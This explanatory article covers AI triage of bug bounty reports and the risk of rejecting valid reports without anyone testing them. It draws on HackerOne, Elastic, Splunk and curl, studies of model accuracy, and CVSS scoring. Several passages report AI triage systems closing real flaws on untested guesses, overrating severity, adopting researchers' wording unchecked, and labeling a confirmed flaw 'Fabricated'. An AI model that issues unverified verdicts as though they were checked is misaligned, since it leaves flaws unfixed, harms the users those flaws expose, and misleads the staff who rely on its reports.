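# AI triage of bug bounty reports and the risk of rejecting valid ones unchecked

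## How bug bounty reports are submitted, judged and closed

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws in systems the company lists. Many companies run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports and often triages them before the company does. Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, new, urgent and within the program's scope (the systems and types of flaw for which it accepts reports). AI systems took on a large part of triage during 2026, and since the summer HackerOne's AI systems have closed many reports before a person has reviewed them. The risk is that a valid report is closed without anyone trying what the researcher described.

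### One report, from submission to verdict

In a hypothetical case, an online shop has a web form where customers look up their old invoices. An outside researcher opens two accounts, A and B, buys something with B, then logs in as A and enters B's invoice number in the form. The server returns the invoice, which shows B's name, address and purchases, because it checks that the visitor is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to the visitor's account.

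The researcher writes this up on HackerOne. The report gives the web address and the reproduction steps (instructions for triggering the flaw). It also describes what an attacker could gain, which here is access to every customer's invoices, since anyone with an account could read them by trying each invoice number in turn. The researcher includes a proof of concept, in this case a copy of the request and the server's response.

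The report starts in a state called New. If the shop pays for HackerOne's triage service, an AI agent reviews the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* (Hai is the company's AI system). The agent may send the report straight to the validation team. When it has enough information and confidence, it may ask the researcher for more details or close the report on its own. Otherwise, a human intake analyst sees the report alongside the agent's assessment and either closes the report or passes it on.

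Suppose the report reaches a validation analyst, who opens two accounts, follows the steps and receives B's invoice. The analyst writes a summary for the shop, suggests a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and proposes a payment from the program's price table. The report then goes to the program staff, the shop's own security people, who make the final decision. Some companies repeat the analyst's work. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook for the software company's security engineers, tells them to "trust but verify" the platform's validation and provides a test environment for reproducing flaws. Once the shop's developers have fixed the form, and perhaps asked the researcher to retest it, the report closes as Resolved.

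An analyst who cannot reproduce the flaw from the steps in a report can set the report to Needs More Info. After more than 30 days in that state, the report automatically closes as Informative, so a report of a real flaw can close because the researcher was busy or lost interest.

### The closing states and what they cost

HackerOne's *Report States* defines five ways for a report to end, most of which move the researcher's public reputation score.

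| Closing state | Meaning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The flaw was real and needs no further action | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action; often used for out-of-scope reports, known issues and risks the company accepts | 0 |
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the company already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no security implications | −5 |
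| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher starts with 100 points and cannot fall below zero. HackerOne awards the seven points for a valid report when it reaches the Triaged state, and takes them back if the report later closes as anything but Resolved. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment.

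When a researcher reports a flaw that somebody else has already reported, the effect on their score depends on what happened to the original report. They gain 2 points if the original is closed as Resolved and the duplicate arrived before the original became public. Their score does not change if the company had fixed the flaw before the duplicate arrived, or if the original was closed as Informative. They lose 5 points if the original was already public. They also lose 5 points if the original was closed as Not Applicable, unless the first researcher had withdrawn it.

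These points matter because HackerOne limits how many reports a researcher with a low score may submit, and a high score can give access to private programs. Individual programs add their own barriers. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, now requires a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good a researcher's past reports were. Since February 2026, newcomers with no Signal cannot report to the project through HackerOne and have to contact its security team over Slack, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A mistaken Not Applicable can therefore make a researcher's next valid report harder to deliver.

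A report's closing state is a poor guide to how it was handled. HackerOne's definitions place many out-of-scope reports under Informative, but GitHub tells researchers in *Raising the bar* that it closes findings on its published ineligible list as Not Applicable. The European platform Intigriti avoids this confusion by using a separate "out of scope" label, described in its *Submission states & close reasons*. Even a confirmed vulnerability can end up as Informative. Since October 26, 2026, the open-source project curl has wanted low- and medium-severity flaws reported publicly on GitHub, and it closes as Informative any that arrive on HackerOne, as its lead developer, Stenberg, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Counting Not Applicable and Informative closures therefore doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong or how many were untested.

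### Unverified rejection

An unverified rejection closes a report as no real issue without any person or machine having tested the researcher's claim. The invoice report could easily be rejected this way. A human or AI reader might note that the screenshots look generic, assume that any modern shop checks who owns an invoice, and select Not Applicable without anyone having sent the request.

By contrast, an analyst can justify a rejection by testing the report. The analyst may follow the steps and find that the server does not return B's invoice. Or the server may return it, but the analyst discovers that A and B belong to the same business account, whose members are supposed to see each other's bills.

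Other reports can be closed without reproducing the flaw. If the form sits on a supplier's website that the program excludes, the analyst only has to compare the address with the scope list, because the report is closed whether or not the flaw exists. Many reports about intended behavior don't need reproduction either. GitLab mentions researchers who report that they can put HTML into Markdown, a simple text format that allows HTML. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes reports that the search company's source code is visible, although the product is open source.

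A triager can tell these cases apart by assuming that everything the researcher says is true. If the report would still be closed, nobody needs to run a test. If closing it depends on disbelieving the researcher about what the server does, only a test can settle the question.

The term "unverified rejection" describes how a verdict was reached, and the verdict may well be correct. Many probably are, since most incoming reports do not lead to a fix. But a reader cannot tell from the record whether a particular guess was right.

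### Why the platforms automated

Elastic estimates that a typical report takes a senior security engineer 30 to 60 minutes, which includes reading it, scoring it and often building an environment to test it. The company received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At that rate, handling them would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one engineer.

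HackerOne dates the surge in reports to February 2026, when more capable AI models came out. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by the company's head of operations, reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record, with volume 130% above a year earlier and 22% above the second quarter. Lee describes January 2026 as part of a "human-only submission era", but curl was already receiving AI-generated reports in 2025. Other platforms saw the surge too. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Immunefi, which specializes in cryptocurrency projects, received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026).

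HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and roughly 25% of them were valid, according to its chief technology officer. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports that this share had held steady throughout the growth. If each report took as long as one at Elastic, March's submissions would have needed some 150 to 300 people working full time. That estimate is surely too high, since spam takes a minute to recognize and Elastic's software is laborious to set up, but it helps explain why hiring alone looked hopeless.

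The valid share of reports may since have fallen below a quarter. In November HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that submissions had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports only 1.9 times, in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). Those figures imply that the valid share fell by about a third, which would take a starting share of 25% to about 17%. Some of the fall may be temporary, because Sprague also said that a growing share of reports was still waiting for an answer from the researcher or a decision from the program. Lee wrote the same month that the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but gave no percentage. A quarter is a fair figure for the spring of 2026 and probably too high for the autumn. On Standoff, a Russian platform, the share was also about a quarter, with 4,700 of 18,400 reports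 accepted between January and September, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026).

Sprague lists duplicates, Informative reports and out-of-scope reports, as well as spam, among the other three quarters, and a duplicate can describe a real flaw.

### What happened at curl

The flood of invalid reports is well documented at curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, guesses that it has thirty billion installations. According to Stenberg's *The pressure*, curl's bounty opened on HackerOne in 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers over $100,000 for them. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% in 2025, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. In May 2025 Stenberg said he had not yet seen a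 valid report made with AI's help (quoted in Simon Willison, 2025).

Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports used to be easy to detect, but the new ones were long, detailed and plausible, and often took some checking to disprove. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March but still paid no bounties.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem by April. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all of them made with AI, and the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%. AI models improved during the same months, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, so the end of the bounty may not be the cause. HackerOne told Computer Weekly that curl's experience differed from that of many other programs, which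 tend to have more staff to screen reports before they reach the developers.

This happened quickly, which makes triage difficult. A reviewer who learned from curl's 2025 reports that a long, polished, machine-written submission is almost certainly worthless would have been badly wrong by the following spring. Many reports that aren't confirmed as vulnerabilities also describe real bugs. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 identified something that needed fixing.

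### Who pays for a wrong verdict

Triage can go wrong by accepting a worthless report or by rejecting a valid one, and different people pay.

A worthless report that passes triage wastes the program staff's time and may earn an undeserved bounty. This is a serious burden for volunteers and small teams. Stenberg wrote that the junk reports of 2025 took a mental toll and were hampering the maintainers' "will to live". Junk reports also hurt good researchers, whose reports wait in the same queue. Shubham Shah, a well-known researcher, said in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* that companies now take far longer to review legitimate reports. Until the platforms fix the problem, Shah does not expect to keep sending original work to certain programs, because they fail to distinguish a ten-year contributor from someone with no credibility. But the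 mistake of accepting a worthless report tends to come to light when someone at the company tries to reproduce the flaw, or when a developer tries to fix it and finds nothing to fix.

When triage rejects the invoice report, the researcher loses the bounty and, under Not Applicable, 5 points. The greater harm is to the shop's customers, who have no part in the process and whose invoices anyone can still open by changing a number. The shop is harmed too if an attacker later finds the form. Rejection also keeps the flaw off the list of accepted flaws, where it would have a severity and somebody could move it up. Companies can be slow to fix even the flaws they accept: by Rice's figures, the number of fixes grew by 19% in a year in which submissions grew by 76%.

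The harm is also very uneven, since a few reports matter far more than the rest. In autumn 2026, a single report led curl to bring a release forward by a few weeks. The project rated the flaw high severity, a grade it had given only twice since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The same release fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

A wrong rejection comes to light mainly if the researcher protests or somebody else reports the same flaw. HackerOne's scoring rules weaken the second safeguard. If an analyst closes the new report as a Duplicate of the earlier Not Applicable report, the flaw stays unfixed and the second researcher loses 5 points as well.

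## Judging whether a report is valid from its text

The simplest automated triage system has a large language model judge whether a report is valid from its text alone. The model runs no tests. It produces the verdict that best fits the text, based on what it learned in training about how software works and how people describe attacks. Reading a report takes much less work than testing it, so reading usually comes first. The AI triage system that Elastic built this year recommends rejecting about 70% of the reports that enter it at the reading stage, without ever trying to reproduce them.

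### What the model has to go on

In *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used a very simple prompt. It assigned the model the role of an expert bug bounty reviewer, included the report and allowed two answers, 1 for a valid vulnerability report and 0 for an invalid one, defined as Informative, Not Applicable or Spam. The model's output included no reasons, and the prompt offered no option for uncertain cases.

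With the invoice report, everything the model received would come from the researcher. Someone could write the same text about a shop whose server does check who owns an invoice, and the model could not distinguish the honest report from the invented one, because only the server's behavior differs. The model also lacks the program staff's unwritten rules, such as an old decision to tolerate a weakness until the company retires the affected system.

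Missing attachments are another problem. Zheng and colleagues passed on only text, so a report that relied on a video or a screenshot arrived without its main evidence. Whoever builds a triage system can choose to include screenshots. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes a system that downloads each screenshot in a vulnerability report and gives it, with the text that precedes it, to a model that can interpret images. But a screenshot still comes from the researcher and can be fabricated. In *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu describe a test of AI models in which HackerOne staff included a report with fabricated screenshots.

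The quality of a report's writing used to give triagers some help in judging it, because clear, well-organized reports often came from careful researchers, as Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. Now anyone can produce such a report with a language model. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects, comparing those that involved AI with others from the same project and quarter. The AI-involved reports were more often complete, by about 9 percentage points, but maintainers did not confirm them any more often. AI help with writing a report made no measurable difference to the odds of confirmation, while AI help with reproducing the bug was associated with odds 2.25 times as high.

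A report's text still gives some indication of whether it is valid. Among reports with a definite verdict, maintainers confirmed 60% of the most complete ones and 38% of the least complete. Some of that gap may arise because maintainers find thin reports harder to confirm and easier to dismiss. Even so, a triage system that rejected thin reports without checking them would lose many real bugs. These were ordinary bug reports, mostly unrelated to bounties, but a bounty program that judges reports by their polish faces the same problem.

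Liu and colleagues also found that maintainers, who can look at the code, had reached no definite verdict on 62% of the reports in which AI had discovered the bug. A prompt that accepts only 1 or 0 makes the model guess in each of those cases.

### Three models on disclosed HackerOne reports

Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne programs had made public, of which 8,542 were valid and 1,400 invalid. They tested the language models GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the plain prompt, and trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on four fifths of the reports. The table gives the results for the remaining 1,989.

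| Model | Accuracy | Valid reports kept | Invalid reports caught | Share of rejected reports that were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% | 32% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 88% | 96% | 43% | 61% |

An accuracy of 82% is lower than the 86% that a rule accepting every report would have scored, since 86% of the reports were valid. Only the trained RoBERTa did better than that rule, by two points.

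The test set held about 1,709 valid reports and 280 invalid ones. GPT-5 rejected roughly 227 reports, of which some 77 were invalid and 150 were valid. It accepted most reports, including most of the invalid ones, yet about two thirds of its rejections were wrong. That share depends on the mix of reports and would be lower in a queue with more invalid ones. DeepSeek caught more invalid reports than GPT-5 but rejected about 260 valid ones.

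According to Zheng and colleagues, most of the errors involved either out-of-scope reports that described plausible vulnerabilities or reports with too little text. One report, which had both problems, consisted of a short description and an image showing that a website revealed the location of files on its server. The flaw was real, but the program closed the report as Informative because the site was out of scope.

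The study's scoring would count a model as wrong for calling this report valid, even though the flaw is real. The same is true of many other Informative reports. The low share of invalid reports caught therefore reflects two failures, believing false claims and not knowing which flaws matter to a program. The published results don't separate them, though only the first is a failure to judge whether a flaw exists.

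### Why disclosed reports differ from the real queue

Valid reports make up 86% of the sample, compared with Rice's figure of roughly 25% for the whole platform, because of HackerOne's default disclosure rules. Either side can ask to publish a closed report. If the other side doesn't respond, a Resolved report becomes public within 30 days, but a report closed in any other state stays private unless both sides agree.

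The invalid reports are probably unusual too. Few companies would publish large numbers of junk reports, and a company that wrongly rejected a report has little reason to publicize it. If such a report becomes public and the company hasn't changed its verdict, it enters the sample labeled as invalid, and a model that correctly judges it valid is marked wrong. Some of the reports also date from 2018 or earlier, years before researchers could use a language model to write them.

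The results may also be biased in the models' favor. Public HackerOne reports show their closing state, so the training data for GPT-5 and DeepSeek may have included some of these reports along with their verdicts. Zheng and colleagues did not test for this.

### Showing the model past rejections

The models may have accepted too many reports because they lacked reviewers' knowledge, so Zheng and colleagues tried supplying it for information disclosure, in which a system reveals something it should keep private. This was the largest category in their data. They sorted past rejections by reason and found 12 kinds of Informative report, including public version numbers, placeholder passwords, and files the company had published deliberately.

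For each new report, their software searched for up to three very similar past reports and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a past report was invalid, the prompt also included the reason. In a separate condition, the prompt contained the program's list of in-scope and out-of-scope systems.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy | Valid reports kept | Invalid reports caught | Share of rejected reports that were invalid |
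|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 78% | 87% | 29% | 30% |
| Report and scope list | 70% | 77% | 33% | 21% |
| Report and past reports | 89% | 89% | 86% | 59% |
| Report, past reports and scope list | 80% | 79% | 86% | 43% |

With access to past reports, GPT-5 caught 86% of the invalid reports instead of 29%, and it kept slightly more of the valid ones. It still rejected 11% of the valid reports.

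More context about a program can make AI triage less safe. When given the program's scope list, GPT-5 rejected 23% of valid reports instead of 13%, while catching hardly any more of the invalid ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lists were too generic to be useful because they consist mostly of web addresses and network ranges. Perhaps the list also gave the model a reason to reject reports it could not match to an entry.

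The gain from past reports may not carry over fully to a live queue. The software retrieved only reports above a high similarity threshold. In a sample of pairs the researchers checked at that threshold, both reports described essentially the same issue. In one example, a report said that a demonstration video had exposed an email address. Given only the report's brief text, GPT-5 classified it as invalid. It changed its verdict after the software retrieved an earlier report, cited in the new one, that clearly explained the same kind of exposure.

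A new kind of flaw has no such precedent. Past mistakes also become precedents. If a program once wrongly rejected the invoice flaw, retrieval would present that rejection as guidance when the next person reports it.

### Elastic's eight stages and product rules

Elastic went further and wrote down what its security team knows about its own products. Its system uses Anthropic's Claude and receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has already marked for validation, so the most obvious junk should be gone before it starts. The analysis has eight stages:

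1. Summarize the researcher's claim, the product and version, and the supposed impact.
2. Decide whether this is a security issue or a misunderstanding of how the product works.
3. Assess exploitability, which Elastic considers the most important stage.
4. Check that Elastic maintains the product and still supports the version.
5. Calculate a CVSS severity score independently of the researcher's.
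6. Work out whether the system could reproduce the flaw automatically, and in what environment.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting the report or asking for more information.
8. Recheck the analysis for wording borrowed from the researcher and for consistency with similar past reports.

Reports go to the sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, only when the recommendation is to reproduce them. A person makes the final decision on every report, but for those recommended for rejection, that person gets an argument and no test result.

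The product rules matter most in the second stage. Some Elastic features fetch data from web addresses that the user supplies. This looks to a general-purpose model like server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Elastic's rules count it as a flaw only if the researcher got around a security control, or if someone without administrator rights could trigger the request. Another rule treats knocking a server offline as a valid bug if a single request can do it, but excludes attacks that use thousands of simultaneous requests. About 40% of the reports in that category describe such attacks.

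Rules like these can justify a rejection without a test, because they apply even if the researcher's whole account is true.

Elastic's other main tool is its past acceptance rate for each category of flaw, which is below 10% for some categories and above 50% for others. The system requires more evidence for reports in categories with low rates, but it doesn't reject them automatically. Elastic says these rules and rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

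That works on average, but the acceptance rate describes other people's reports. A researcher who finds a real flaw in a category with a low acceptance rate has to clear a higher bar than one with equally good evidence in a category with a high rate, so wrong rejections will tend to concentrate in the low-rate categories. Elastic also describes the check as flagging analyses that are more generous than the historical rate, but mentions no matching flag for harsher ones.

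### The second reviewer

A separate Claude process then reviews each analysis. It assesses the original report independently before it receives the first verdict. If the two verdicts fundamentally differ, the system stops and gives both to a human engineer. In Elastic's validation tests, the second review caught inflated severity scores, overlooked product rules and too much reliance on the researcher's claims in about 15% of cases.

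Elastic had good reason to worry about the researcher's wording, since early versions of its system adopted the report's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) likewise found that language models overrate severity when they read bounty reports. Wording can also make a model more likely to dismiss a real flaw. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether models could spot vulnerable code. Compared with neutral wording, one way of framing the code made every model miss more flaws, and another made every model find more. A model might therefore underrate a serious flaw that a researcher describes modestly, but Elastic's examples of errors its reviewer caught all involve reports that the first analysis had treated too generously.

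A second AI reviewer also helps less than a second independent person would. When Prins and colleagues tested three models from two companies, 75% of the errors were common to at least two of the models, and a majority vote barely improved the results. Elastic's reviewer and first analyst both run on Claude, so their errors probably overlap more than those of models from different companies.

### How accurate the tuned system was

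Elastic tuned its rules by comparing the system's recommendations with its staff's past decisions. It began with 300 past reports, examined every disagreement, added rules and tried again. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision presumably means the share of reports the system recommended accepting that Elastic's staff had accepted.

Elastic does not publish the share of valid reports that the system rejected. But the four figures together narrow it down, if Elastic scored every report as either accepted or not accepted and used the same sample for all four figures.

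Suppose the first version recommended accepting a share *q* of the reports. At a precision of 52%, it wrongly accepted 0.48*q*. It misclassified 25% of all reports, so it wrongly rejected 0.25 − 0.48*q*. The valid reports are those it rightly accepted plus those it wrongly rejected, so their share is 0.52*q* + (0.25 − 0.48*q*) = 0.25 + 0.04*q*. The wrongly rejected share cannot be negative, so *q* is at most about 0.52, and valid reports made up between 25% and 27% of the sample.

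The tuned version had 16% errors and 68% precision. By the same reasoning, the valid share of reports is 0.16 + 0.36*r*, where *r* is the share it recommended accepting. If the valid share is 25% to 27%, *r* must be between about 25% and 31%, and the tuned version wrongly rejected between 23% and 32% of all valid reports. Rounding in Elastic's figures could widen that last range to roughly 13% to 40%.

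The tuned system, at 84% accuracy, probably still recommended against about a quarter of the valid reports in the sample. The first version's 75% accuracy was no better than rejecting every report, which would have been right 73% to 75% of the time. These figures don't show how many valid reports the first version rejected, so it's unclear whether tuning raised or lowered that number.

Elastic found direct evidence that the rules went too far in at least one category when it ran the system on its full history of more than 3,300 reports. The system wrongly rejected more reports of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, than the sample had suggested. Elastic says the system had become too strict about such reports. The system also wrongly accepted more reports of injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a system's input, than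 expected. The 300 reports in the sample had included too few of either kind to reveal these problems. Elastic responded by adding examples of past decisions, reorganizing the rules and adjusting the thresholds for individual categories.

Elastic's system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. The company had calibrated the system's rules on its full history, so the system may have had an advantage on these reports that it won't have on new ones. Elastic says that performance on novel reports "is the number that matters." Agreement is also a weaker standard than correctness. If an analyst rejected a valid report without testing it and the system rejects it too, the result counts as a success.

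### Splunk's rule for missing proof

Splunk, which makes software for searching and monitoring company data, handles doubtful cases differently. Its system also relies on detailed product knowledge, as Nitu explains in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, but it requires evidence for a negative verdict. To call a report a duplicate, the system must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. To conclude that a product is working as designed, it must find support in the documentation, source code, configuration or behavior of the running software. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the report stays "incomplete."

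Under this rule, a reader could not reject the invoice report by assuming that any modern shop checks who owns an invoice. A person or program would have to find the check. Elastic asks for more evidence before accepting a report in a doubtful category. Splunk asks for evidence before rejecting one, so a report stays open when its text doesn't show whether it is valid.

When a case involves checking code, Splunk has two AI reviewers examine it separately, on different models where possible, and compares their findings only after both have finished. Unresolved disagreement blocks the verdict. When the evidence is sufficient, the system posts its verdict to an internal ticket, where a person can change it. Staff still decide on bounties and communicate with researchers.

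Splunk's rule leaves people with incomplete reports to work through, and Nitu gives neither the number of these reports nor an accuracy figure. Nitu argues that a claim such as "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of reports, known answers and measured errors. That is right, but it applies equally to Nitu's own evidence, which is that earlier kinds of mismatch stopped appearing after two months and hundreds of reviewed test runs. Splunk's rule looks like the better protection against unverified rejection, but nobody has shown how many valid reports it saves.

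### Newer models and the direction of their errors

GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and HackerOne got better results with somewhat newer ones. Prins and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 judge publicly known vulnerabilities, using both the vulnerable code and the repaired version. All three were right more than 80% of the time with a generic set-up and about 98% of the time after HackerOne improved the instructions and tools. In tests with reports about a web application, a hasty three-line report of cross-site scripting fared as well as a detailed one.

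These models could read the source code, which made up for what the reports left out, but a triager on a bounty platform often has no access to the company's code. Some of the improvement also came from having the models compare the code before and after a repair, which isn't possible for a newly reported flaw. Even with the code, GPT-5.5 once labeled a confirmed flaw "Fabricated" and then called it valid on the next run with identical input, so a system that reads each report only once would have kept the wrong label.

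Untuned models tend to accept too much. The clearest evidence that instructions can reverse this is in AWS's *The state of AI for security*, which tested 12 models on code samples, about half of them vulnerable and the rest safe but suspicious-looking. With a direct prompt, the models missed at most about 5% of the vulnerable samples but flagged 41% to 99% of the safe ones. When the prompt required proof that an exploit would work, they raised far fewer false alarms but missed 7% to 44% of the vulnerable samples.

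| Model | Safe code flagged, direct prompt | Safe code flagged, proof required | Real flaws missed, direct prompt | Real flaws missed, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 10% | 2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 59% | 1% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 25% | 5% | 17% |

AWS discarded samples that leading models classified easily, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary code, and none of the samples was a bounty report. Only the direction of the change carries over to bounty reports. With one new instruction, GPT-5.4 went from missing almost none of the real flaws to missing a third of them, and every other model in the test also missed more.

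Changing the model can have a similar effect. Mazlumoglu, Van Der Velde and Wijpkema (*We Benchmarked Opus 4.7 on Vulnerability Validation. Here's What We Found*) report that Opus 4.7 produced about 3.5 times fewer false positives than Opus 4.6 on publicly known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 caught nearly every real vulnerability, and they still see a use for it where a team must not miss any. On a second set of findings, which human analysts had labeled valid or invalid, the two models recognized valid ones equally well. An upgrade that looks like an improvement on one test can therefore miss more real findings on another. Models from different companies also differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini diverged distinctly in how they separated security bugs from ordinary ones.

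Trained classifiers offer more control, because they return a score and the builder can choose the cutoff. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort warnings from an automated code-analysis tool. On the warnings the tool could not confirm, the best model removed 75% of the harmless ones from the manual queue when set to keep 90% of the exploitable ones. A prompt that asks for stronger evidence has no cutoff to adjust, and to find out how many valid reports it rejects, its builder has to test it on reports whose validity is already known.

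## Judging exploitability and severity from a description

A verdict on a bug report usually combines three judgments: whether the system behaves as the researcher describes, whether a realistic attacker could gain anything from that behavior, and how bad the result would be. For the invoice report, sending the request shows whether the server returns B's invoice to A. Whether an attacker gains anything depends on who can open the form and what those people are already allowed to see. The severity depends on what an invoice contains and how many invoices the attacker can read.

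Triagers often merge the questions of whether a bug is real, who can exploit it, and how much harm it could do. If a report describes a form that exposes invoices, "no security impact" can mean that the triager doubts the server response in the report, believes that only employees can open the form, or thinks that the invoices are harmless. A researcher who receives that verdict doesn't know which of these to rebut.

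### Elastic's three exploitability questions

Elastic makes its triage system answer three questions about exploitability:

1. Who is the realistic attacker? The system matches the access that the attack requires to a type of person, from an anonymous visitor to the administrator of a whole installation.
2. Does that person already have equivalent access by legitimate means?
3. Does the attack depend on a non-default setting?

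It then classifies the flaw as exploitable, constrained (a real bug limited by its prerequisites) or theoretical (dependent on conditions unlikely in practice).

Any customer with an account could carry out the invoice attack. The flaw is exploitable because customers are allowed to see only their own invoices and the form is part of the normal website. Changing one fact can change this assessment. If only the shop's billing staff could open the form, and they could already look up every invoice, the attacker would gain nothing. If the form belonged to shop software that many companies install, and the vendor shipped it switched off, the flaw would still be real but would affect only the shops that switched the form on. Elastic's system might then call it constrained.

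In all three cases, the proof of concept could show a logged-in user asking for an invoice and receiving it. It doesn't show what else that user is allowed to see or which settings are standard, so a model that lacks these facts has to guess.

### How CVSS turns ratings into a score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports security incident response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight base metrics.

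| Metric | What the analyst rates | Invoice form |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low |
| Privileges required | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | Low (a customer account) |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None |
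| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into something that a different security authority controls | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information the attacker obtains | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None |

Each rating stands for a fixed number. Attack vector, complexity, privileges and interaction form the exploitability part of the score:

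8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

When the scope is unchanged, the impact part is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where the letters stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. High confidentiality loss counts as 0.56 and None as 0, so the impact part comes to 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The two parts add up to 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, a Medium score. Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0.

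An analyst who considered only the one invoice in the proof of concept might rate the confidentiality loss as Low, which gives a score of 4.3. If all three impact ratings are None, the score is 0, however easy the attack is.

FIRST's rules partly match Elastic's questions. Under FIRST's rules, analysts count only the access that an attacker gains, so a flaw that gives billing staff nothing new has no impact. But if an attack needs a particular setting, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to assume that the setting is on, provided it is reasonable. A flaw in an optional feature can therefore have a high CVSS score and still count as constrained at Elastic. Elastic says its exploitability assessment directly influences the CVSS score. If its system lowers a score because a feature is off by default, that departs from FIRST's rule.

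People also apply these rules inconsistently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document triggers, about 60% rated the attack vector as local, which is the official answer, and 40% rated it as network. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. When a model's score differs from the published one, it may therefore be no further from it than a second analyst's score.

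### How models scored 240 bounty reports

*Narratives Mislead*, published in October 2026, tested whether language models could score full bounty reports. Its benchmark is 240 public reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on all eight ratings. Eight models scored the reports under up to four kinds of prompt each, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt. The prompts were a plain request and versions that added reasoning steps, one worked example, or both.

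| Method | Correct severity level |
|---|---|
| Always answering Medium | 39.2% |
| Better of two conventional models based on word frequencies | 42.9% |
| Best model with a prompt | 49.6% |
| Best model with additional training | 56.3% |

The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the training settings by their results on the same 240 reports.

The models overrated severity more often than they underrated it. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. Some of these errors were small, but between 5% and 42% of predictions missed the correct level by two or more steps. With a worked example in the prompt, no model identified more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none identified the only None report. However, one combination underrated 48% of the reports.

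All eight models are old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and four of the others are small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o. *Narratives Mislead* argues from this that better models would not help much, but the result is weak evidence about models released almost two years later.

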